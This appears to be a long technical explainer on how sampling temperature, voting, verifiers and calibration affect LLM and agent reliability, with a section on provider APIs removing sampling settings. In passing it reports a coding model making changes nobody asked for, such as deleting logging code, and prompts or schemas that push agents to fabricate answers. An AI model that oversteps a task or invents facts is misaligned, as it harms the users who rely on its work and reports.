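*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-level voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

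Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for choosing moves, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call.

Instead of fixing the number of votes, the program kept sampling until one reply was ahead of every other by k votes. With k = 3, a step could end at 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2. If the correct reply has probability p and a single wrong reply has the rest, the correct one wins with probability

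P(correct reply wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For replies of normal length, the error rate was roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of getting every move right is practically zero for k = 1, 35% for k = 2 and 99.9% for k = 3. The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger k.

The first vote used a temperature of 0 to include the model's best guess among the candidates, and later votes used 0.1. Although these settings are close to greedy, the model seldom repeated an error. In an earlier test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps at a temperature of 0.1, and no step went wrong both times. If the error rate was about one in 1,000, each run would have had around ten errors, so the test would probably have revealed mistakes that the model made every time.

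The program also threw out any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. Few replies were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. The filter mainly helped by reducing the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Without it, this happened more often than it would have if errors were independent.

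The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one step needed 18 rounds of voting. In the example wrong replies for that step, the model read a stack from the wrong end and mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk. Two of the wrong replies proposed the same move but described the resulting position differently. The program counted only exact matches, so it treated them as separate candidates, which may have helped the correct reply win.

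### What the votes cost

At three or more replies per step, the puzzle took over 3.1 million calls. Extra rounds on difficult steps added almost nothing to the total. The expected cost is approximately

cost ≈ c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

Here c is the cost of one reply, s is the number of steps, and v is the share of replies that pass the filter. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost for several models before choosing one. GPT-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models, and the more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than it did even if they had never made an error. Cognizant (2025), the company whose lab ran the experiment, reports that small models without reasoning gave the most reliability for the money.

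Voting on larger pieces of the task would take far more compute. If each reply covers m steps, its vote is useful only when nearly all of those steps are right, so compute rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m − 1) for the same k. With p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per reply and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### How far does the puzzle carry over?

The Towers of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for voting. The prompt contained a working strategy, every step had exactly one correct move, and the model needed only the current position and previous move to find it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a model's ability to carry out a plan, not to come up with one.

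In a preliminary experiment, models broke multiplication problems into smaller ones and voted on how to do so. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step toward tasks that don't come with a plan, but arithmetic still has exact answers.

Leaving earlier replies out of the prompt may have mattered as much as voting. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, where the prompt included earlier replies, voting helped only slightly.

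A research agent rarely knows its steps in advance, because what it reads on one page determines where it looks next. Two different searches can both be reasonable, and the one most samples choose may not be the most useful. Some of the agent's tasks are more like the puzzle, such as copying a figure from a given table or entering an order number in a form. Voting is most promising for these, provided the samples don't all misread the source in the same way.

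### Web agents that vote at every step

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested step-level voting on more open-ended tasks. Their agents used gpt-oss-120b to click, type and search on websites. At each step, the model proposed several actions and the scaffold carried out the most common one. They tested the agents on WebArena-Lite, where a program checks the results of 165 tasks, and Online-Mind2Web, where another model judges the results of 300 longer tasks on real websites.

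| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

Using ten times as many tokens improved results on WebArena-Lite by 4.4 points, though some of that gain may be luck. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell steadily as the number of votes rose, by 7.5 points in total. The researchers ran that benchmark only once per setting, but a decline that large and steady is unlikely to be pure chance.

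Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for equivalent actions were split between different wordings. Alternatively, the most common action may often have been wrong, in which case voting would have made the agent choose it more consistently. Success rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Instead of counting votes, an agent can use an arbiter, which is a further call to the same model that reads the candidates and picks one. This raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% with five samples, but made almost no difference on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote, and the agent succeeded on 35.0% of the tasks where this happened, compared with 46.9% of the others. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks give the arbiter more chances to overrule the vote.

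Lee and colleagues therefore called the arbiter only when the vote was close. This raised success to 47.9% on WebArena-Lite and 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web. It used slightly fewer tokens than five-way voting on WebArena-Lite and slightly more on Online-Mind2Web. These success rates are the best from a range of thresholds tried on the same tasks. The average over all thresholds on WebArena-Lite was 45.6%.

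Sampling several plans did not consistently improve success. With two plans and four actions per plan, success rose from 38.8% to 43.2% on WebArena-Lite but fell from 83.3% to 80.6% on GoBrowse, an easier benchmark. A method that repeatedly merged several plans into new ones succeeded on only 35.2% of WebArena-Lite tasks. Choosing the final plan at random worked as well as having the arbiter choose it, so Lee and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the merging.

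### Counting answers with different wording

A program can count multiple-choice answers directly, but it would treat "$4.2 billion" and "4,200 million dollars" as different answers unless they were grouped first. Lee and colleagues used a language model to group equivalent actions, such as ending a task with "N/A" or "Not found", and instructed it to keep two actions separate when in doubt. On GoBrowse, grouping raised success from 83.3% to 84.5% with eight samples and from 81.8% to 82.1% with 16. Those gains are only about four tasks and one task out of 341, respectively, though Lee and colleagues call the step necessary.

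Grouping answers can introduce errors. If the grouping is too strict, a correct answer with several common wordings can lose to a wrong answer with only one. If it is too loose, it may combine revenue figures for different years. Long reports are harder to group because two reports can agree on most facts and disagree on one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that majority voting does not easily extend to such open-ended output. Voting on each claim separately would be more practical than voting on whole reports.

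Voting can prevent fabrication if "I don't know" counts as an answer. In the earlier birthday example, greedy decoding made up a date even though "I don't know", at 5%, was more likely than any single date. In a vote over 200 samples, "I don't know" would get about ten votes, while the most popular date would rarely get more than four. "I don't know" would therefore usually win, because the other votes would be split among many dates. Voting would fail if the model gave one wrong date more often than it answered "I don't know".

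This works only if the system can select "I don't know" as the final answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model to select the most accurate of several answers and tells it never to choose "None". That may raise scores when every question has an answer, but a deployed research agent could end up making a false claim instead of admitting that it found no answer.

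### When can a verifier beat the majority?

A verifier is a program or model that scores each candidate answer. The developer can keep the candidate with the highest score or weight each vote by its score. Unlike a majority vote, a good verifier can select a correct answer that appears only once.

Suppose each sample has a 20% chance of being correct, and all wrong samples give the same answer. With five samples, the chance that at least one is correct is 67%, but a majority is correct only 6% of the time. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted answers, the system is right about 54% of the time. If the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers instead, the system's accuracy falls to 31%.

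Software tests can distinguish correct samples from incorrect ones, and they helped DeepSWE's developers choose among 16 attempts. For factual claims, the closest equivalent is to open the cited source and check whether it contains the figure. This catches a fabricated figure even when most samples agree on it, but it can't catch an error in the source.

Verifiers that only read and score an agent's record perform less well. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one was correct by about half. Majority voting, pairwise comparison and having the model judge its own attempts all fell well short of this upper limit, and some results got worse with more attempts.

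Li and colleagues tried GPT-5 as an outside judge, and it generally did worse than the models did at judging their own work. They suggest that models can assess their own solutions more easily. However, they scored the self-judgments only on correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would have received a perfect score. The result therefore doesn't show that models are good at rejecting their own errors.

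*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) reports a similar gap on function calling and software issues, and using a larger model as the judge did not help much. Scores can also be too close together to be useful. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined an existing verifier's scores on 36 command-line tasks where some of the five runs succeeded and others failed. The median difference in scores was only 0.049, and the difference was below 0.02 on 14 tasks.

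For search agents, *TRACE* (2026) proposes using evidence from all completed runs to select one of them, instead of counting final answers. This could help when only one run found the decisive page. The selected run may still contain errors, but the method does not risk adding more by writing a new answer.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Agents can also discuss their answers instead of voting. Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, tested this on qualitative coding, or labeling text by theme. They used 579 utterances from online mathematics tutoring and eight labels, such as "greeting" and "guiding feedback". Two agents labeled each utterance separately and then discussed any disagreement. If they still disagreed, a third agent decided.

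The researchers combined three temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1.0) with six pairings of personalities, such as bold and empathetic, giving 18 configurations. They ran these on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and compared the results with labels from trained people.

In all six models, higher temperatures made the agents less likely to agree in the first round. Accuracy fell slightly with temperature for two models and did not change significantly for the other four. Agents agreed more often at low temperatures largely because they made more similar choices, whether right or wrong.

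Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. Compared with a single agent, the group's results ranged from 3.9 points worse to 0.1 points better, depending on the model. Borchers and colleagues compared the two methods for each combination of model, label, temperature and personalities. Of the 70 statistically significant differences, 65 favored the single agent. The five that favored the group involved the same model and label.

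The accuracy measure was not very sensitive, because each label applied to only about 8% of utterances on average. A system that assigned no labels would have matched the human decisions about 92% of the time, and none of the six models did better than 90%. The discussions also contained little argument. In 150 conversations that ended with the correct label, the agents gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns.

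## Do sampling settings change how well confidence matches accuracy?

Sampling settings matter most when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers. A lower temperature makes a model give its top answer more often without making that answer any more likely to be true. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one of two answers a probability of 70%. At T = 1, about 70% of its samples contain that answer, which matches its chance of being right. At T = 0.5 about 84% do, and with greedy decoding nearly all do, so agreement overstates the answer's chance of being right.

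Confidence can also come from the model's token probabilities. Sampling temperature doesn't change the logits behind them, so probabilities computed at T = 1 are the same under any sampling settings. Some software applies the temperature before reporting probabilities, so developers should check whether theirs does. A third source is a statement in words, such as "I am 90% sure". The model samples that percentage like any other text, so it may differ between runs.

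### Rescaling confidence without changing the answer

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, as sampling temperature does, but its purpose is to correct the model's reported confidence without changing which answer it chooses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized it for image and document classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

To measure how far confidence is from accuracy, they sorted a network's answers into groups by confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

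calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two options, and always picks the option it assigns the higher probability.

| Group | Answers | Share correct | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident | 60 | 80% | 95% | 81% |
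| Less confident | 40 | 60% | 70% | 60% |

At T = 1 the gaps are 15 and 10 points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points. Raising T to 2 divides the logits by 2, which takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 19 to 1 become about 4.4 to 1, so 95% confidence drops to 81%, and the calibration error falls to about 1 point. The more likely option stays the same on every question, so the model still gets 72 of the 100 right.

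Using 2 as the sampling temperature would be a mistake because it would lower the model's expected accuracy from 72% to 62%. The model would pick its less likely option on 19% of the first group and 40% of the second.

Guo and colleagues chose the constant that gave the correct labels the highest probability on a separate set of labeled examples. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, this cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters raised the error to 25.49% because it overfit the small labeled set.

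Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the top choice. They also warn that if the model gets every labeled example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would set its confidence to 100% on everything. This can easily happen by luck when the labeled set is small.

### Preference training made models overconfident

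After learning to predict text, many chat models go through post-training that includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training. On part of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the probabilities that the pre-trained model gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was correct, but the match was much worse after post-training. On a separate collection of exams, the two versions were equally accurate on average, which suggests that post-training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

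In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published a year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported the same problem in a model trained with RLHF. They explained that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Setting the temperature to 2.5, which divides the logits by 2.5, largely fixed the calibration on several tests. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. They described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that no single temperature could fix.

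Calibration also differed greatly between models of that period. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers with an average assigned probability of 96% were correct 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's answers were correct only 55% of the time.

Asking a model to state its confidence is one way to avoid relying on distorted token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 on three sets of questions. After temperature scaling, the models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated than their probabilities, often with less than half the calibration error.

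Preference training can distort stated confidence too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model, which scores responses during RLHF, gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, statements expressing certainty 0.8, and statements expressing doubt −1.9. A model trained on such scores learns to avoid expressing doubt. Even at the maximum sampling temperature, the language models in the study used expressions of certainty more often than expressions of doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that adding a confidence score to a response could also bias reward models.

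### Reasoning can break calibration as well

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact tokens. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was correct. Their experiments covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and response style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

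Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including the smallest ones. Many of the models with further training were not, and those were usually overconfident. For Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also gone through preference training was clearly overconfident.

Reasoning before answering had a separate effect on calibration. On mathematics problems, base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct even when its lead over the others was small. Models with further training were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on a harder set of problems.

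Nakkiran and colleagues attribute these results to how base models learn. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. It could predict its training text better by giving those answers slightly less probability, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But the model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing the first token, how likely it is to reach each answer. It usually can when the question asks for a capital city, but not when the question requires a long calculation, because it has to do the calculation first.

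To test the theory, researchers trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose answer distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Some steps of the theory are proven and others have only partial support, but the experiments fit it well.

The models in these experiments were prompted to reason step by step. Newer reasoning models learn to do so through reinforcement learning, so they combine both conditions that disrupted calibration. The theory allows them to be well calibrated but gives no reason to expect it.

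Changing the sampling temperature is unlikely to fix the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A lower temperature usually increases agreement between samples, which would help where a model is underconfident, as on GSM8K, but make the mismatch worse on the harder problems where it is overconfident.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

The largest group's share ignores how the other samples are spread. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, takes all the groups into account. The system samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes

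SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of samples in group k. Suppose an agent samples ten answers to a question about a company's revenue. If six say $4.2 billion, three say $3.9 billion and one says $4.6 billion, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Differences in wording don't count as uncertainty.

If all ten answers have the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0. Greedy decoding makes this happen on almost every question, whether the answer is true or false, so the measure is only useful at a temperature above 0. Even then, it misses any error that the model repeats in every sample. Majority voting has the same weakness, because both methods depend on the samples disagreeing.

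Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how common this blind spot is in *From Tokens to Semantics*. They tested three OpenAI models, the newest being GPT-5.4, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on seven sets of questions, usually sampling ten responses per question at a temperature of 1. Among the questions where the model hallucinated, the share whose responses all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of invented financial texts.

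The 99% probably overstates how consistent the models were. The researchers grouped the responses by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring how similar the lists were. Two summaries that differ only in a company name or a figure get almost identical lists, so the samples may have disagreed about facts without raising the semantic entropy above 0. Comparing individual claims might reveal more of these disagreements.

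A model's answers can also disagree without being wrong if the question is ambiguous. One AmbigQA question asks for the size of a criminal jury, which varies by jurisdiction, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct.

Pawar and colleagues scored each detector by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more uncertain than a randomly chosen correct response. Guessing scores 0.5. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the set of questions. Another detector used token probabilities to measure how much the model's average confidence varied between responses, and it scored between 0.56 and 0.81.

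Token probabilities can reveal some errors that all the samples share, because a model may repeat a wrong date while giving its digits a fairly low probability. But they also miss many of these errors. When all the responses had the same meaning, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations looked more certain than the typical correct answer, and a useless signal would give 50%. The method also requires a provider that still returns token probabilities.

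### Does a higher temperature make errors easier to detect?

Pawar and colleagues repeated their tests at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally produced more variety but didn't consistently improve detection. The contrast was clearest for a trained classifier that combined semantic entropy with token probabilities. On AmbigQA, its score peaked at 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 and fell to 0.461 at 1.2. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, its score rose from 0.634 at 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2.

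Extra variety may help when it breaks up a false consensus. On HotpotQA, the share of questions with a single group of answers fell from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose, which gave the classifier more disagreement to use. On AmbigQA, much of the added variety may have come from other valid answers. But each set had only about 200 questions, and scores on sets of this size were typically uncertain by about 0.1 either way. The gain on HotpotQA could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the fall on AmbigQA.

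*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a more consistent benefit. Its detectors read attention maps, which record how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes. When Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, all the detectors compared in the paper did better at higher temperatures. Each temperature was tested with equal numbers of true and false answers, so the improvement doesn't simply reflect a larger share of errors. The method works only on models whose internal values the developer can read, which excludes most models behind an API.

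A detector can catch a larger share of errors at a higher temperature and still miss more of them. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that hallucinations at higher temperatures may differ in kind from those at lower ones. Suppose a model makes 100 consistent errors at a low temperature and a detector catches 30 of them. A higher temperature adds 100 random errors, which are easier to spot, and the detector catches 80 of those. Its detection rate rises from 30% to 55%, but it now misses 90 errors instead of 70.

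Raising the temperature can even make samples agree more, because the sampler applies it to one token at a time. Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token example that a higher temperature can make whole texts less varied. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 40% of the time at T = 1 and otherwise guesses one of 100 equally likely names. Two samples then match about 16% of the time, mostly because both say "I don't know". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "I don't know" to 31% but leaves the names equally likely, so two samples match only 10% of the time. Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often this matters in real models.

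A system can write the answer it will use at a low temperature, then measure its uncertainty by drawing separate samples at a higher temperature and checking how many disagree with that answer. CoCoA, one of the methods Pawar and colleagues tested, compares a main answer with sampled alternatives in this way and multiplies their average difference by the model's uncertainty about the main answer. It gave the best results on AmbigQA for all four models.

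### Can agents tell when they have failed?

For an agent, it is often most useful to know whether the whole task succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at a temperature of 0 for models that allowed it and at the provider's default settings for reasoning models. After each run, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

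Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, scoring it as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. The true scores are probably even lower, because five runs are too few to estimate p well, and squaring turns the error in that estimate into a higher score on average. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 when p is estimated from five independent runs.

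The agents took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The models with an adjustable temperature ran at 0, so deliberate sampling can't explain their inconsistency.

The study measured the agents' calibration and their discrimination, which is whether successful runs receive higher confidence than failed ones. It measured discrimination with AUROC, the same metric used for the hallucination detectors. An agent can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration, but its reports don't help identify which tasks failed. Another agent with the same success rate might report 95% after every success and 65% after every failure.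 Its calibration error is 23 points, yet a person who checked every task below 80% would catch all the failures.

Recent models were clearly better calibrated than earlier ones, and the Claude models did especially well on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct from incorrect results, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. This is a serious limitation if an agent is supposed to hand its doubtful cases to a person. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because applying one temperature to every stated confidence doesn't change their order.

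Errors in a benchmark can make an agent look overconfident. The original τ-bench airline set had 50 tasks, and earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. When an agent solves such a task and reports high confidence, the result is scored as a confident failure. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the flawed tasks, calibration improved more noticeably than any other measure.

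The study can't show whether sampling settings affect an agent's calibration, because it didn't compare temperatures. Reasoning models generally had higher overall reliability than similar models without reasoning, but they also ran at different sampling settings. Each benchmark used only one scaffold, and 26 tasks are very few for judging whether an agent can recognize its failures.

### Confidence over a whole run

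An agent's confidence at one step is a poor predictor of whether its final answer will be correct. Multiplying the confidence values from all the steps is also unreliable, because one error often leads to others and agents correct many of their errors.

Text from earlier steps can also hide an error from measures of confidence. In the earlier contract example, an unlucky draw made the agent write "March" in its notes instead of "May". Ten reports sampled from those notes will probably all say "March", which would make their semantic entropy 0. If the agent then rates its own work, it will see a report that agrees with its notes.

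Sampling can reveal this error only if the samples start before the agent writes the note. If it writes "March" in one run out of ten, most of ten complete runs will produce "May" and expose the mistake, whereas ten reports based on the same faulty notes will not. Complete runs use far more computing time, and tasks with irreversible actions can't be rerun this way unless the agent works in a test environment. An option that uses less computing time is to reread the contract several times without the notes in the prompt and compare the dates. Neither approach will catch a misreading that the model repeats every time.

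## Which settings should a deployed agent use, and which can still be changed?

Developers who build agents on the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic mostly can't choose the temperature any more. They can still choose the model, how much it reasons, the format of its output, its instructions and how often it retries. With open-weight models, developers can still change every sampling setting.

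### What the providers allow

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove temperature and top-p from requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it answers or acts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set a temperature for either model.

Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three settings for Anthropic's newest models too. In 2025, Anthropic let callers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both.

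Google deprecated the settings on 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash. That model ignores them, and Google said future generations would return an error. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model instead uses a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64.

| Models | Can callers set temperature and top-p? | If a request sets them anyway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI says to remove them |
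| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" | OpenAI says to remove them at other levels |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | No | The API ignores them |
| Gemini 4 | No | Google says to remove them |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | No | Non-default values return an error |

Older models that accept the settings are only a temporary option. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 30 November 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

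OpenAI's rule also covers log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. Some hallucination detectors need them, so those detectors no longer work on GPT-6 models with reasoning turned on. Developers can still sample several answers and compare them, or ask the model how confident it is. On GPT-6.1 Terra, they can also turn reasoning off to get log-probabilities back, but these would then be for an answer written without reasoning, which may well be worse.

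Google now sells a partial replacement, Gemini Decision 1. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, it came out in November 2026 and returns "calibrated" yes-or-no and category decisions. A developer could use it to judge whether a page supports a claim, after checking its calibration on their own documents.

### The reasons they give

Google has said the most. Its prompting guide for Gemini 3 strongly recommended a temperature of 1.0, and Google warned there that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Its later migration guide says that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". That sounds as if the model adjusts its temperature as it goes. Since Gemini 3.6 Flash has fixed values, Google more likely means that it has chosen the values itself. (The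 same guide ends with a list of tips, one of which is still to experiment with the sampling settings.)

Google's warning about loops is plausible, because several open-weight models loop at low temperatures. But Google gives no data for it, and 3DCodeBench found no such drop in performance for Gemini 3 Pro and Flash.

Some users reported the opposite of what Google warned about. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a programmer says that at temperature 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes, such as deleting logging code, and that 0.3 gave far better results. The post gives no counts, and people who saw no difference had little reason to post. But it describes a failure that ordinary benchmarks could miss, since an agent can pass its tests and still delete useful code.

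Neither Anthropic's migration advice nor OpenAI's guide explains why the settings were removed. Anthropic recommends using prompts to guide its models and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

We can only guess at providers' other motives. They may have trained their models at one temperature and found that others work less well, as may have happened with DeepSWE. Another possible motive is watermarking. Anthropic adds an invisible statistical mark to Claude's text, and says that on six older models the mark may be unreliable when a caller changes temperature, top-p or top-k. But the timing doesn't fit well, because Anthropic removed the settings from Opus 4.7 in April and announced the watermark for that model in November. OpenAI could be withholding log-probabilities because they make it easier to train a copy of a model, but it doesn't mention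 copying in its guide.

### When a setting is silently ignored

When an API accepts a setting but ignores it, the developer gets no warning that something has changed, as they would from an error message.

Google's automatic rerouting makes changes to sampling settings easy to miss. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Users in another forum thread, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, had reported that 3.5 Flash still let them change the temperature through the API. If they were right, a program that set the temperature to 0 may have started sampling at 1.0 that day without any change to its code. On 1 December, Google began sending Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Releasebot lists the removal of sampling settings among the changes. Copied code adds to the problem, because Google's *Content generation parameters*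 has an example that sets temperature 0, a top-k of 20 and a seed on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Software between the agent and the provider can also hide a change. Anthropic's API rejects a temperature setting for Opus 4.7, but the routing service OpenRouter accepts the request and drops the setting. Bifrost, a similar gateway, ignores requests for Gemini's log-probabilities. The programming library TanStack has moved its sampling settings, and values left in the old place have "no effect at runtime".

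Ignored settings can invalidate an experiment. Gemini 3.6 Flash samples at temperature 1.0 whatever value is requested, so a team that compares temperature 0 with temperature 1 is testing the same setting twice. It will find no difference, and may conclude that temperature doesn't matter for its agent. Its logs will also show temperature 0 for runs sampled at 1.0, which could mislead anyone who investigates a failure later.

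A quick test can show whether the setting works. The developer asks for a random number between 1 and 100, 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at 1.0, with as little reasoning as the model allows. Suppose the model's favorite number has a probability of 60% at 1.0. If the server ignores the setting, the chance that all 20 replies in the first batch match is about 1 in 27,000, so varied replies at "temperature 0" are a strong sign that the setting does nothing. (If the second batch matches too, the developer needs a question with less predictable answers.)

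### What effort, schemas and instructions control

Reasoning effort changes how much text the model writes before it answers, and often how much evidence it gathers. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 uses tools substantially more at its "high" and "xhigh" levels in search and coding, and that low effort risks shallow reasoning on moderately complex tasks. Google recommends a medium or high level when Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite works as an autonomous agent, because at lower levels it may stop using its tools too early. An agent that opens four pages instead of one may make fewer factual errors, but the extra effort doesn't change the sampler's odds for each token given the text so far. More reasoning also means more random draws, and developers have to measure whether higher effort makes an agent more or less repeatable.

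Anthropic warns that "max" effort can lead to overthinking on simple tasks, and that lowering effort on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the answer itself. The default effort level is "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" for Claude Fable 5.2, so a developer who switches between them without setting the level changes both the model and the effort.

An output schema describes the form an answer must take, such as a date or a number between 0 and 10. Software usually enforces it by removing every token that would break the form, much as a cut-off rule removes unlikely tokens. This prevents malformed tool calls, but a schema that requires a two-digit number still accepts an incorrect one.

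A badly designed schema can make an agent fabricate facts. Suppose a contract doesn't state its end date, and the model gives "null" a probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over various dates. If the schema allows only dates, the software removes "null" and scales the dates' probabilities up to total 100%, so the agent invents an end date every time. If the schema allows "null", an agent sampling at T = 1 invents a date 10% of the time.

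Schemas can't make an agent use a tool, either, and Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that force a tool call. Anthropic recommends asking for the call in the instructions and using a strict schema so that any call has the right form.

Instructions can change the order of the model's probabilities, which temperature can't do. If two price lists disagree, an instruction to use the newer one can make the less likely price the more likely one. Google recommends explicit rules like this to make output more deterministic, but the model still samples at random. Suppose the rule gives the right price a probability of 98% and the wrong one 2%. At T = 1, an agent that has to apply the rule 50 times gets every price right in only 36% of runs. Lowering T to 0.5 would raise that to 98%, and no change of effort or schema has the same effect.

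### Starting values for open-weight models

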